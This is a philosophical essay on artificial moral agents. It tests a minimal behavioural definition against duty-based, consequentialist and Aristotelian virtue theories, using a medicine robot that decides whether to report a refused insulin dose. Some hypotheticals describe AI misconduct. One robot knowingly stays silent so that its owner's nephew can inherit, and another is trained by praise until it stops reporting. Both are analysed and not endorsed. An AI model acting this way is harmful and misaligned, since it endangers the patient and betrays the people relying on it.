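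Duties can also be set out as a simple list of rules. Rautenbach and Keet, for example, model a Christian divine command theory, which judges acts by the Ten Commandments. A robot could obey the commandment against killing whatever its motives, but the one against coveting concerns a state of mind.

Under theories like these, an act is right if the behaviour is right and an agent performs it. They therefore help the minimal definition about as much as consequentialism did.

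### W.D. and Ross's duties

Anderson and colleagues based their program W.D. on Ross's theory. Ross listed seven duties: fidelity (which includes keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence, or not harming others. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it holds unless a stronger one overrides it. The Andersons' article in Philosophy Now gives the example of a promise that would cause great harm if kept. Ross offered no formula for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, so a programmer has to add one.

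W.D. used a weighted sum. For each available act, whole numbers record how far it satisfies or violates each duty. The program multiplies each number by the weight of the duty, adds up the results, and recommends the act with the highest total:

Total = Σ (weight of duty × degree of satisfaction or violation).

Suppose the medicine robot has promised the man that it will keep his refusals private, and he refuses his insulin. Only three of the seven duties apply, and each is given a degree from −2 (seriously violated) to 2 (fully satisfied). The figures are invented.

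| | Report | Keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | −2 | 2 |
| Beneficence | 2 | −2 |
| Non-maleficence | −1 | 0 |
| Total with equal weights | −1 | 0 |
| Total if beneficence counts double | 1 | −2 |

The program's recommendation depends largely on the weights. It recommends keeping quiet when the weights are equal, in which case the man may die, but recommends a report when beneficence counts double.

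W.D.'s sum has the same form as Jeremy's, with duties in place of pleasures. Rautenbach and Keet see the approach as a version of deontology in which duties come in degrees. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on the numbers standing for duties. If someone relabelled the fidelity row "risk of complaints" and kept the same figures, W.D. would give the same advice. So W.D. can tell people what their duties require without acting from duty itself.

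### MoralDM and protected values

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program that attempts to model how people actually make moral decisions. Psychologists have found that people treat some things, such as human life, as sacred or protected values, and refuse to trade them off whatever the consequences. MoralDM chooses the act with the best outcome unless a protected value is at stake, in which case it becomes less sensitive to outcomes and tends to choose inaction.

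In one test case, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. MoralDM scores diverting the convoy at 1,000 − 100 = 900 and doing nothing at −900. Because causing deaths violates a protected value, MoralDM treats the two scores as roughly equal and does not divert the convoy. Most participants in the original psychological study made the same choice.

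The program uses a parameter k, which runs from 0 to 1, to decide whether two scores are close. They are close if they differ by no more than k times the larger one, ignoring minus signs. Dehghani and colleagues say that the protected value raises k from 0 to 1 in the convoy case, which makes the scores close. Their rule as stated does not give this result, since the scores differ by 1,800 and the limit is 900 even when k is 1, but their intention is clear enough. If the scores are still far apart after the adjustment, MoralDM chooses the better outcome despite the protected value, so its prohibitions are not absolute.

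MoralDM matched the participants' choices in all eight scenarios of one experiment and 11 of 12 in another. Dehghani and colleagues count a decision as correct if it agrees with what the participants chose, so these results show that the program can imitate people's judgements. They don't show that the participants were right, for example, to let 1,000 people starve. Anyone who uses MoralDM as evidence of moral behaviour must also claim that the participants were right, which any utilitarian would dispute.

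MoralDM also reaches its answers in two ways, by applying rules about protected values and by looking for similar cases it has already solved. In four of the 12 scenarios, the rules gave no answer. For instance, the program had no rule for inferring that Israelis might regard land as a protected value. In three of those four, it still reached the participants' answer through similarities to earlier cases, such as one about a nature preserve. MoralDM therefore sometimes made the choice its rules were meant to produce, even though it didn't reach that choice through the rules.

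## Virtue: right acts and the character behind them

Kant judged an act partly by the reason for it. In virtue ethics, the character of the person who acts for such reasons also matters. The minimal definition includes virtue ethics among the theories that moral behaviour may rest on, so it would be awkward if the two turned out to be incompatible.

Virtue ethics offers a standard for right action that a machine could meet by its behaviour alone. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, quotes the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's formula that an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent would characteristically do it in the circumstances. A medicine robot that reports a refusal of insulin does what a kind and honest nurse would do, so it meets this standard. But Aristotle, the main source of Western virtue ethics, denied that doing what a virtuous person does is enough to make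 someone virtuous.

### Aristotle's conditions

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book II, chapter 4, Aristotle discusses a puzzle. He has claimed that people become just by doing just acts, but anyone who does just acts would seem to be just already. He answers that someone can write a grammatical sentence by chance, or because somebody else told him what to write. In the same way, someone can do a just act without doing it as a just person would. To do that, he has to meet three conditions:

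- He knows what he is doing.
- He chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
- He acts from a firm and unchanging state of character.

Aristotle adds that knowledge matters little for having a virtue, while the other two conditions matter enormously.

The fixed-rule medicine robot fails the first condition because it compares a drug's name with a list and doesn't know what a missed dose does to anyone. It fails the second because it doesn't choose to report, let alone choose reporting for its own sake. It might meet the third, because its list stays the same when the man is rude or the night is long.

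But this is firmness in a very weak sense. Aristotle remarks that nobody could train a stone to rise by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. The stone's tendency to fall could hardly be firmer, but it isn't a virtue, because people acquire virtues through practice. The language-model robot comes closer, since training shaped its behaviour, although only tests can show how stable that behaviour is. Even so, a virtuous person is firm largely in what she cares about and chooses, and a machine that chooses nothing cannot be firm in that way.

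As with Kant's account of moral worth, failing these conditions doesn't show that the robot isn't a moral agent, since thieves and cowards are moral agents and fail them too. To exclude the robot, an Aristotelian has to show that it can't have vices either, and the second condition offers a way to do this. Aristotle thinks small children and animals do things voluntarily but do not choose, in his sense of deciding after deliberation. If the robot doesn't choose either, it can be neither just nor unjust.

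### More than a record of good acts

A nurse may have told every patient the truth for ten years without meeting a family that begged her to lie. Whether she is honest also depends on what she would say to such a family. A virtue is a disposition, a tendency to respond in certain ways if certain situations arise, even if they never do.

Virtue is a disposition to feel as well as to act. Aristotle separates the virtuous person from the self-controlled one, who does the right thing but has to overcome a desire to do something else. Kant saw moral worth in a grieving man who helps others without any inclination to. Aristotle would think this man still lacked full virtue, because a generous person enjoys giving.

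Virtue also requires practical wisdom, or *phronesis*, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. Suppose the man refuses his hay-fever tablet and says he won't be needing tablets any more. The fixed-rule robot keeps quiet, because hay-fever tablets are not on its list. A wise nurse would realise that the refusal might have nothing to do with hay fever, and would sit down and talk to him.

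Engineers could add this remark to the robot's rules, but people hint at despair in countless ways. The language-model robot might well detect the hint, because it learned from examples and can respond to wording that wasn't in them. Nobody can write practical wisdom down as a set of rules, which is therefore a serious problem for the fixed-rule robot but much less of one for a trained system.

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that training isn't enough either. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine could have a counterpart of what Aristotle calls natural virtue, good habits without practical wisdom. They compare this to the morality of a nice teenager, who means well and copes with ordinary situations. Full virtue also requires knowing when to break a rule and which of two values matters more in a given situation.

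Groff and Symons give the example of someone who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but then gets the chance to fulfil a lifelong wish to see the band Primus. A teenager might insist on keeping the promise, while an adult might forgive a missed watering. Groff and Symons doubt that a trained system could rank the two values without being arbitrary. It might need another set of examples to learn which value should take priority, and they ask whether that training would in turn need ranking against something else.

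This regress is less serious than it looks. People also learn to rank values partly from examples, and they do so with a finite number of lessons. Language models can already discuss the geraniums sensibly. Stenseke answers the related argument that machines only follow rules by pointing out that a neuron fires or doesn't according to a simple threshold, but a person made of such neurons does not follow rules in the same way.

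Groff and Symons also object, more deeply, that practical wisdom is a power that no pattern of responses to stimuli could amount to. They warn that calling it a disposition may turn it back into a habit. But the only regularity they find in a wise person's conduct is that she reliably identifies the right thing to do. If a machine did the same, watching it would not reveal what it lacked. Their objection therefore depends on a theory of what powers are, and someone who rejects that theory can reject the objection too.

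### Making and acting

Aristotle also distinguishes making from acting. Making aims at something beyond itself, such as a chair, which we can judge without knowing who made it or why. Acting well is its own goal. To judge whether a gift was generous, we need to know something about the giver, since a politician may give money to the poor only to get into the newspapers.

Some philosophers in Aristotle's tradition use this distinction against Formosa and Ryan's case for building AMAs. They argue that machines can only make things, because people set a machine's goal and the machine at most finds the best means to it. In their view, a machine can be excellent in the way a tool or technique is, but moral praise and blame belong to the people who build and use it.

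Aristotle offers a test that helps to separate craft from virtue. In a craft, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who can't avoid it. A teacher who misspells a word to test the class can still spell. With the virtues the reverse holds, so a nurse who deliberately ignores a patient's dangerous refusal of medicine is worse than one who overlooks it. If a medicine robot only practises a craft, deliberately failing to report a refusal should reflect better on its skill than failing by mistake. Most people would find the deliberate robot more worrying than a faulty one, but perhaps only because they would expect it to do worse things later.

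The distinction between making and acting is hard to apply to the medicine robot. When the robot reports a refusal, it doesn't leave behind a product like a chair. Its report aims at the man's health, but so does a nurse's. Her report is an action in Aristotle's full sense because she can choose it as the right thing to do, which was his second condition. The argument from this distinction therefore shows why the second condition matters so much, but it doesn't add an independent reason to exclude machines.

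### The right reasons, and cars in Bucharest

The philosophers Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp distinguish being virtuous from behaving virtuously. Gibea and Uszkai (2026) adopt their argument and apply it to self-driving cars in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*. On this view, a virtuous agent has to do the right thing for the right reasons and in the right circumstances.

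A machine can do what looks from outside like the right thing, but Constantinescu and Crisp hold that it does not act for the right reasons. In their view, a virtuous person's reasons are part of her way of being and shape how she experiences a situation. A machine has no such experience and infers what to do from patterns in data. It also lacks the practical wisdom to judge the circumstances, because it has no character developed over a lifetime. They would therefore deny that a machine meets even Aristotle's third condition, that the act come from a firm character, if "firm" means more than "unlikely to change".

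The argument depends on the claim about experience, because calculation alone doesn't rule out acting for a reason. A chess player calculates, but she still has a reason for moving her knight. Someone who thinks an agent can have reasons without experiencing anything will not be persuaded. But if the argument works, it supports the stronger conclusion that an Aristotelian needs. Gibea and Uszkai say that a car is neither virtuous nor vicious, however it drives. They therefore reject ethical behaviourism, the view that performing like a being with moral status is enough for having it, as an account of virtue.

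They still think engineers should try to make cars behave as if they were wise. Their goal is "functional driving phronesis", the ability to make driving decisions that suit the context and draw on experience. One of their examples is a junction in Bucharest where two lanes turn right and a third leads to new lanes for going straight on or left. At rush hour, cars queue to get into the third lane. By informal convention, drivers already in it cut across a painted traffic island to reach the new lanes early, which makes room for the others. Gibea and Uszkai consider this wise, although they say that crossing another painted island there would be dangerous.

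One proposal is to train cars to imitate idealised local drivers. A car in Bucharest would learn to move off quickly when the light turns green, while one in Thessaloniki would learn to take more care around scooters. The proposal describes a design and reports no experiment. People would still have to do the hardest part, which is going through the training data and deciding which manoeuvres are wise and which are merely selfish. The car would then reproduce the results of other people's practical wisdom.

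That would satisfy the minimal definition if the domain was Bucharest. The example also shows how much the permitted acts can depend on local custom. A car that always behaved well in one city could behave badly in another, even if the written traffic rules were the same.

### Stenseke's artificial virtues

Stenseke quotes the minimal definition and sets out to design machines that meet it through virtue ethics. He notes that a survey of more than 50 machine ethics systems found none that focused mainly on virtue. He thinks artificial virtue is feasible only if engineers stop trying to capture everything virtue ethics says about human beings.

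In his design, a virtue is a disposition in an artificial neural network. The simplest such network is a single unit called a perceptron, which outputs 1 if w × x + b is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise. The input is x, and training can adjust the numbers w and b. In the medicine robot, x could be the harm score of a refused dose, with w fixed at 1, and the robot would report the refusal when the unit outputs 1.

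| Value of b | Vitamin tablet (0) | Hay-fever tablet (1) | Blood thinner (6) | Insulin (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Keep quiet |
| −3 | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Report | Report |
| 1 | Report | Report | Report | Report |

The robot is negligent when b is −10 and a busybody when b is 1. Any value of b above −6 and no higher than −1 gives the right answer for all four drugs. Stenseke compares this to Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness.

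The robot learns from a reward that he calls eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. Developers choose what the reward measures, and training strengthens a disposition when an act raises the reward and weakens it when an act lowers the reward. Suppose the reward is the man's health, b starts at −10, and each harmful silence raises b by 2. The robot keeps quiet about insulin once and about the blood thinner twice, and the man falls ill each time. These three mistakes raise b to −4, and the robot then gets all four drugs right. Its makers should probably train it in a simulation, since the same mistakes would harm a real patient.

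But the reward could also be praise, one of Stenseke's examples. If the man resents every report and scolds the robot, training will lower b until the robot never reports anything. Stenseke also describes a selfish reward for possessing food, which an agent could increase by stealing. The traits that make it a successful thief would be its virtues by his functional definition. He leaves the choice of reward to developers and admits that this raises the question of whether they will choose well.

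With b at −3, the perceptron also computes the same sum as the welfare calculator, which subtracts 3 from the harm score. That sum can therefore represent a virtue or a calculation of consequences. The difference is that the perceptron learned the −3 from experience.

Stenseke keeps Aristotle's ideas that virtues are lasting dispositions, that they serve some further end, and that they should suit an agent's role. He gives up human-like reason, autonomy and consciousness, and uses "phronesis" (practical wisdom) broadly to mean learning from experience. Aristotle agreed that practical wisdom takes experience, which is why he thought the young lack it. But a wise person also understands what is worth pursuing, whereas a robot that learns to seek praise has no way of noticing that praise is the wrong thing to seek.

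### Virtues for things that are not people

Ohlhorst (2025), in *Virtues for AI*, denies that such a reward is eudaimonia. Eudaimonia is the agent's own flourishing, and it is unclear what that would be for a current AI system. Stenseke's machines pursue a value that someone else has set, so Ohlhorst calls the design Platonist, by which he means that its virtues aim at an external good.

In his own proposal, he defines a virtue broadly as an excellent disposition, without starting from human psychology. He thinks virtues for AI should suit what AI systems are and can do. A virtue need not be moral. A sharp knife has a practical virtue because it cuts well, and an image generator that reliably produces attractive pictures has an aesthetic one.

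Ohlhorst separates reliabilist virtues from responsibilist virtues. A reliabilist virtue is a disposition that reliably delivers some good, such as true answers. A responsibilist virtue also involves good motivation, as Aristotle's moral virtues do. Ohlhorst thinks that existing systems can have reliabilist virtues but that many lack the resources for responsibilist ones. He bases this partly on the claim that machine-learning models cannot plan or really solve problems, which is no longer true of leading models. But planning doesn't require good motives, so this progress doesn't show that the models have them.

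He recommends an account by the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who defines a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. This account deals well with the faulty robot, whose random report of a refused vitamin tablet on the morning the man had a stroke was accurate but not apt. If a robot reports a refusal of insulin because it reliably detects dangerous refusals, its report is apt, whatever the robot's motives.

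Ohlhorst keeps Aristotle's idea that virtues are excellent dispositions and that excellence depends partly on what kind of thing has them. In the reliabilist version, he drops the requirements of right feeling and of choosing an act for its own sake. He also drops the unity of the virtues. Aristotle thought practical wisdom brings all the moral virtues with it, so nobody could have one fully and lack the others. A robot that reported every dangerous refusal but sold the man's medical records could have an excellent disposition of Ohlhorst's kind in one narrow area, but Aristotle would say it had no full virtue.

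Some virtue theorists would accept a behavioural definition more readily. Ohlhorst mentions Julia Driver, a consequentialist about virtue who holds that a trait is a virtue if it produces good outcomes. Someone who accepted the definition on Driver's grounds would again be taking the standard of good behaviour from consequences.

### Dispositions and motives

"Capable of" in the minimal definition can refer to a machine's clean record so far or to what it would do across a whole domain. A virtue ethicist should prefer the second reading. The program with the millennium bug had a clean record on New Year's Eve 1999, but it had a disposition to go wrong the next day. It would have been excluded if the definition had required full compliance or reliability across a domain that included that day. Similarly, what the nurse would say to a family that begged her to lie counts for or against her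 honesty.

This reading still leaves out the motive. A shopkeeper might want to cheat but never do so because he is certain that God watches every sale and punishes fraud, a belief that nothing in his life will ever shake. He would fail the test if the domain were widened to include a day on which he lost his faith, but no such day will come. In every situation he could actually face, he is as reliable as an honest man. Aristotle would still not call him honest, because he does not choose honesty for its own sake.

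## What the definition includes and what it leaves out

Under the minimal definition, a cash machine is an artificial moral agent if paying out the right sum is enough to avoid immoral behaviour. So is a thermostat, and perhaps even a medicine robot that nobody has switched on. Yet a cash machine has no way of cheating its customers, unlike a shopkeeper who is honest only because he fears God.

Most people would find these results odd, for several reasons. A machine may have nothing moral to do, it may be unable to do wrong, or it may do right only by accident. A defender of the minimal definition needs a different reply to each complaint.

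### Machines with nothing moral to do

A living-room thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It never wrongs anyone, but only because neither action is wrong. A defender of the definition can exclude it by requiring the machine's domain to include situations in which a different response would wrong somebody.

The cash machine passes this test because a customer who gets too little loses money that belongs to her. Anderson and Anderson point out that even a simple cash-dispensing machine raises ethical questions. The machine itself has nothing to gain or lose, but the same may be true of a nurse who decides whether to tell a patient the truth. Her choice is a moral one because of how it affects him.

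The definition also excludes some machines that are safe. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Fabio Fossa imagines a robot that feeds a seriously ill patient whose judgement is still sound. She decides to stop eating, but the robot keeps feeding her, without hurting her physically. If it is wrong to feed her against her will, the robot behaves immorally.

### Machines that cannot do wrong

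Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, compare calling a cash machine honest to a child calling a favourite doll good. We can ask about a generous politician's motives, but they think we cannot do so with a machine that cannot depart from its algorithm. They think we should just call such a machine reliable. Aijaz, in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, likewise says that a moral agent must be capable of not doing the right thing.

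A defender can reply that most people could not bring themselves to torture a child, yet they are still moral agents. But they cannot do it because of what it would mean for the child, and they are capable of plenty of other wrongs. The cash machine's inability comes from how engineers built it and has nothing to do with caring about its customers.

*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) turns this thought into a test. Mousetraps and toilet-tank valves are agents in the technical sense, because they detect something and respond without human help. But they deserve no praise or blame, because humans supplied all their rules. The same is true of a machine that got its rules from another machine, if those rules can be traced back to people outside the system. An adult human can deserve praise or blame because she supplies some of her own rules. All four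 medicine robots fail the test. The language-model robot fails because its developers trained it.

The test gives the right answer for mousetraps but is harder to apply to people. A child gets her first moral rules from adults and later revises them with a capacity for learning that she did not choose. If she still counts as supplying her own rules, a robot that revises its rules from experience might too. According to the paper, the robot differs because the program that revises its rules stays as humans wrote it. But a person's basic way of learning may also stay the same all her life. The remaining difference is that no human designed the person's way of learning, and it would be strange if moral agency depended on that.

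Many builders of AMAs see the inability to do wrong as an advantage. In their contribution to the *Responses*, the Andersons say that they do not want their machines to be able to act unethically, and that the designers and builders should be blamed for any unethical behaviour. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, leaves open whether being good requires the freedom not to be good, but she does require some choice about which goods to pursue and how.

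It isn't always obvious whether a machine can do wrong. Winfield recalls in the same collection that he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of code. When someone edits a robot's code to make it aggressive, that person makes the choice. Even if the ethical robot was always capable of aggression, it doesn't follow that the robot had been choosing to avoid it. Similarly, if a drug made a gentle man violent, that wouldn't show he had been choosing gentleness over violence.

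Fossa suggests defending the definition more simply, by accepting that it is wide. He notes that a standard definition of an agent in computer science applies to both people and thermostats. That definition serves its purpose of helping engineers build artificial agents, though it may seem too broad to a philosopher. The minimal definition could be useful in the same way even if it includes cash machines. However, a wide definition can confuse the debate about whether to build AMAs if some participants are thinking of cash machines. Formosa and Ryan, who favour AMAs, reserve the term for Moor's explicit and full ethical agents, partly because nobody disputes that machines should be safe and reliable.

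### Doing right by accident

*From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) discusses Powers and Johnson's example of a speed bump, which is designed to slow cars down, and a pothole, which does so by accident. Machines can also do the right thing by accident. Moor's program with the millennium bug had good effects before 2000 only because the dates it would mishandle had not arrived yet. A switched-off medicine robot does the right thing when it doesn't report a refused vitamin tablet, but it wouldn't report refused insulin either.

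DeBaets rules out such cases by defining "moral" as having "a non-accidental orientation toward the good". An agent or act with this orientation can be moral or, if it fails to achieve the good, immoral. An agent or act without it is amoral, and this includes the pothole, the program and the switched-off robot. The cash machine is less clear, because its designers intended it to pay people what they were owed. But DeBaets also requires a moral agent to want to be moral, and says that a machine that only follows rules, and breaks down when they conflict, is not a moral agent.

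A defender of the minimal definition could say that requiring reliability is enough to rule out accidents. If the domain includes dates after 2000 and refusals of insulin, neither the program nor the switched-off robot will pass. But an agent can also behave well reliably by coincidence. Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys only so that other children will play with him, and who would stop if refusing to share got him more time to play. In a nursery where sharing always gets him more time to play, he shares as reliably as a generous child would. Widening the domain to include nurseries where it doesn't would reveal the difference, but, like the God-fearing shopkeeper, he may never face those situations. A robot that sought only the nurse's approval would be in a similar position if she approved of exactly the right reports.

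Doing good by accident doesn't rule something out as a moral agent. A thief who steals a car without knowing there is a bomb in it may accidentally save a whole street, and he is still a moral agent. The pothole doesn't qualify because it can only do good by accident.

### Agents who do wrong

So far the definition has seemed too wide, but it can also seem too narrow. A poisoner is a moral agent, yet defining moral agents as people who behave well would exclude her. That definition uses "moral" as praise, although in "moral agent" the word identifies a kind of agent.

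The words "capable of" seem to solve the problem, because the poisoner could have served the tea without the arsenic. She was capable of behaving morally even though she did not. This fits Brey's account of what people expect from moral agents. We expect adults to behave morally in the sense that we think they should, although we know they often don't.

But the solution fails if "capable of" means "reliable". Suppose a café owner serves 10,000 cups of tea and poisons ten of them, so she acts permissibly 99.9% of the time. If the definition requires at least that level of reliability, she stops being a moral agent when she poisons an eleventh customer. The definition would then excuse her because she had killed more people, which a definition of moral agency should not do.

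If one permitted act is enough, the poisoner is a moral agent no matter how many people she kills. But the medicine robot that tosses a coin and a fraud program that once sends an honest birthday greeting are then moral agents too. Including wrongdoers this way makes the definition even wider than when it included only reliable machines such as the cash machine.

When people say the poisoner was capable of acting better, they usually mean something between these two readings. She knew what arsenic does, could have left it out, and decided not to. This is a sensible account of an unused ability, but it refers to knowledge and decisions, which the minimal definition does not mention.

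The same problem arises for machines that reason well and choose to do harm. Suppose the language-model robot works out that the man may die without his insulin, and concludes that it ought to tell the nurse. It then keeps quiet, because the man's nephew owns the robot and wants his inheritance. Under the reliability reading, the definition excludes a robot that regularly does this sort of thing but includes the cash machine. Yet the robot seems a much better candidate for a moral agent than the cash machine, because it has considered what is right and acted against it.

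The robot is doing exactly what the nephew wants, so a defender can't easily dismiss it as faulty. A more plausible defence is that engineers use "artificial moral agent" to name what they are trying to build, and they are not trying to build a robot like this. That use of the term is reasonable, but it makes "moral" a word of praise, so an artificial thing could be a moral agent without counting as an AMA.

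### Acts that can be wrong and agents who can be blamed

Semler distinguishes two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent is one whose actions can be morally wrong. A responsible moral agent is a deontic agent that can also deserve blame for its actions. Not all deontic agents are responsible ones.

Semler takes one example, Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, from the philosopher Michael McKenna. Lennie, who has a serious cognitive impairment, kills animals and eventually a person without meaning to. He knows to some extent that he has done wrong, but Semler does not consider him responsible. Semler says the same about psychopaths, assuming they know which acts are wrong but cannot fully appreciate the reasons against them. Semler acknowledges that the evidence about real psychopaths is mixed.

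Semler also argues from individual acts. If someone forces a man to steal his coworker's dog, the theft is wrong even though the man is not responsible for it. Since an act can be wrong without anyone deserving blame for it, there could be agents who are never to blame for their wrong acts. Lennie is a better example than the coerced thief, because coercion arguably makes some thefts permissible, but hardly anyone would say that what Lennie did was permissible.

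Another objection is that Lennie and older children are responsible, but to a lesser degree. Semler replies that responsibility comes in degrees, but that an agent's acts either are or are not open to judgements of right and wrong. This is probably too sharp a division for a child who is just learning what "naughty" means, and Semler allows that there are vague cases. People also don't call the acts of such agents wrong merely to teach them a lesson, since they call psychopaths' acts wrong even when they expect this to have no effect.

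The distinction affects whom we can blame when something goes wrong. If a bank puts a giraffe in charge of security and the giraffe carries off some money, it has done nothing morally wrong, and we can blame the manager who gave it the job. But if a government puts a child in charge of welfare benefits and she distributes them unfairly, Semler thinks that she acts wrongly and that nobody is responsible for that wrong, though the person who appointed her is responsible for a different one. A medicine robot that fails to report a refusal might resemble either the giraffe or the child. If it is like the giraffe, people need only ask what its makers and owners did wrong.

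The minimal definition can hardly be meant to describe responsible moral agents, because it does not mention blame, which is why Reiter and colleagues had to add accountability. It comes closer to describing deontic moral agents, because the contrast between moral and immoral behaviour makes most sense for something whose acts can be wrong. But it picks out the wrong things, since it includes the cash machine, whose mistakes are not moral wrongs, and under the reliability reading excludes the nephew's robot, whose silence might be a moral wrong. Semler requires a deontic moral agent to have mental states and moral concepts, and holds that no amount of moral behaviour could make up for lacking them. Semler suggests calling machines that only behave like moral agents "moral agents*", with an asterisk, which is a more accurate name for what the minimal definition describes.

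### Whose standard of immoral behaviour

Suppose the robot reports that the man has refused his insulin. His daughter is grateful and thinks keeping quiet would have been immoral, but he is furious and thinks it was immoral to report him. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the *Responses*, observes that any decision in a moral dilemma is likely to seem "unethical" to those who disagree with it. He distinguishes such decisions from violating someone's rights out of self-interest, which he thinks nobody needs to program a machine to do. Whether the robot counts as an AMA may therefore depend on whether we use the daughter's standard or her father's.

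Some disagreements disappear once people agree on what a robot is for. In the same collection, Erica Neely considers a robot whose elderly owner asks for a fourth glass of wine. If he agreed to have a robot that looks after his health, it should probably refuse, but if it is only there to help with physical tasks, it should bring the wine. In palliative care, even a health robot might bring it. But the father and daughter both know the medicine robot is there to look after his health, and they still disagree about whether this justifies overriding his wishes.

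A defender of the definition could count behaviour as immoral only if nearly everyone condemns it. Formosa and Ryan point out that all plausible ethical theories forbid killing people purely for fun, and that there is broad agreement on the rules of war and the principles of medical ethics. The Andersons would not let machines act autonomously where there is no consensus about what is right. Counting only widely condemned behaviour gives the definition a clearer standard, but it does not help with the insulin case, where the robot could not even ask the nurse what to do without telling her about the refusal.

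Aijaz offers a procedure for challenging a machine's moral decisions instead of a single standard. It applies only to explicit ethical agents, so nobody would use it against a cash machine. People can challenge a decision on any of five grounds:

- Ethical: the decision was wrong according to some valid ethical theory.
- Epistemological: the machine had false, missing or biased information.
- Explainable: it cannot adequately explain its decision.
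- Empirical: it had the right information, but its decision did not work in practice.
- Evaluative: people cannot give it feedback, intervene or override it.

If the robot kept quiet, the daughter could object that her father might die. If it reported the refusal, the father could object that it had violated a duty to respect his privacy. Aijaz accepts any valid ethical theory that takes account of the relevant facts and does not spread personal biases, so both complaints could be legitimate. The procedure lets each of them object, but it does not determine who is right. Aijaz also says that human decisions must take precedence over the machine's, but that doesn't settle the matter because the father and daughter are both human.

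The procedure is a sensible way to find and correct bad decisions, but it shouldn't be part of the definition, because a decision can be wrong even if nobody ever contests it. If a machine counted as avoiding immoral behaviour as long as nobody successfully challenged it, a robot could qualify because its patient was too ill to complain and had no family. Aijaz acknowledges that challenges usually come after a product's release, and that a machine may make millions of decisions before anyone challenges it.

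The table applies the reliability reading of the minimal definition, replacing "software or robot" with "person" where necessary. If one permitted act were enough, every case in the table would qualify. The third column follows Semler's account.

| Case | Does it meet the minimal definition? | Can its acts be morally wrong? | What explains the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-room thermostat | Yes, unless the domain must include moral choices | No | Nothing it can do would wrong anyone |
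| Cash machine | Yes | No | Engineers gave it no way to cheat |
| Switched-off medicine robot | Only if the standard consists entirely of prohibitions | No | It does right only when doing nothing is right |
| Program with the millennium bug | Not if the domain includes 2000 | No | Its early success was an accident |
| Robot that feeds an unwilling patient | Not if feeding her is wrong | No, unless it has mental states and moral concepts | Being safe is not the same as being moral |
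| Toddler who shares to get playmates | Yes, as long as sharing pays | No | He has no moral concepts |
| Poisoner | Not if she poisons people too often | Yes, and she is responsible | She could have done right and chose not to |
| Lennie | No | Yes, but he is not responsible | He has only a limited grasp of right and wrong |
| Robot that keeps quiet for the nephew | No | Yes, if it has mental states and moral concepts | It works out what is right and acts against it |
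| Robot that reports the refused insulin | Yes by the daughter's standard, no by her father's | Only if it has mental states and moral concepts | People disagree about what is immoral |

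## Whether a moral agent needs reasons, understanding or consciousness

According to Semler, the robot that keeps quiet for the nephew does wrong only if it has mental states and moral concepts. Other philosophers think a moral agent also needs free choice, feelings, or a life in which its decisions matter to it. The minimal definition requires none of these, so a sound argument that any one of them is necessary would refute it as an account of moral agents. But showing that a moral agent can do without feelings would not prove that good behaviour is enough.

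### Beliefs and desires of its own

In 2006 the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computers cannot be moral agents because they lack mental states. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, set out her conditions. The agent must cause an event with its body, and the event must matter morally. The direct cause must be an internal state consisting of the agent's own beliefs, desires and similar states, which together give it a reason to act. Her argument is roughly this:

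1. A moral agent must be able to act, and not merely behave.
2. Behaviour is action only if the agent's own beliefs and desires cause it.
3. Computers have no beliefs or desires of their own.
4. So computers are not moral agents.

When a medicine robot reports that a patient has refused his insulin, it causes an event that matters morally. But in Johnson's view, the robot doesn't believe that he is in danger or want to help him. She grants that computers have a kind of intentionality, but only what their designers gave them. She thinks future systems will still be products of human decisions, however independently they behave.

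One reply compares machines with corporations. A company has no brain, yet people say it believes its rival is weak and wants to enter a market. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts to achieve those goals. Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, applies this account to machines. A thermostat set to 25°C in a room at 15°C behaves rationally if it heats the room. If it tried to cool the room to 10°C instead, we could not make sense of it as an agent.

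Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Laukyte says we can explain the thermostat's behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires, though she doesn't think it really wants anything. Johnson could accept this, since her premise is about beliefs that a machine really has. A better reply to Johnson comes from functionalism, the theory that a belief is any state with the right causal connections to perception, behaviour and other mental states. A robot could then believe that the man is in danger by having a state that his symptoms cause, that makes the robot call for help, and that goes away when he recovers.

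List and Pettit require more before anyone can hold an agent responsible. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge what is right, and control what it does. Laukyte imagines a military robot that comes across a child soldier about to shoot at civilians. The robot faces a moral choice whether or not it recognises one. Laukyte thinks it can also have control, because its designers don't take control away from it, just as neurons don't take control away from a person. But the comparison is shaky because designers, unlike neurons, have plans for the agent.

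Laukyte considers moral judgement the hardest condition for a machine to meet. A company can judge that a plan is wrong because its directors can, but a robot contains no people who could make that judgement. She thinks robots could learn from watching people, though she concedes that they might not understand what is right about the behaviour they copy. Semler also points out that corporations contain conscious people, so someone who thinks moral agency requires consciousness can accept companies as agents and still exclude robots. According to Laukyte, List and Pettit themselves seem to have rejected the parallel between companies and robots, although they had very simple robots in mind.

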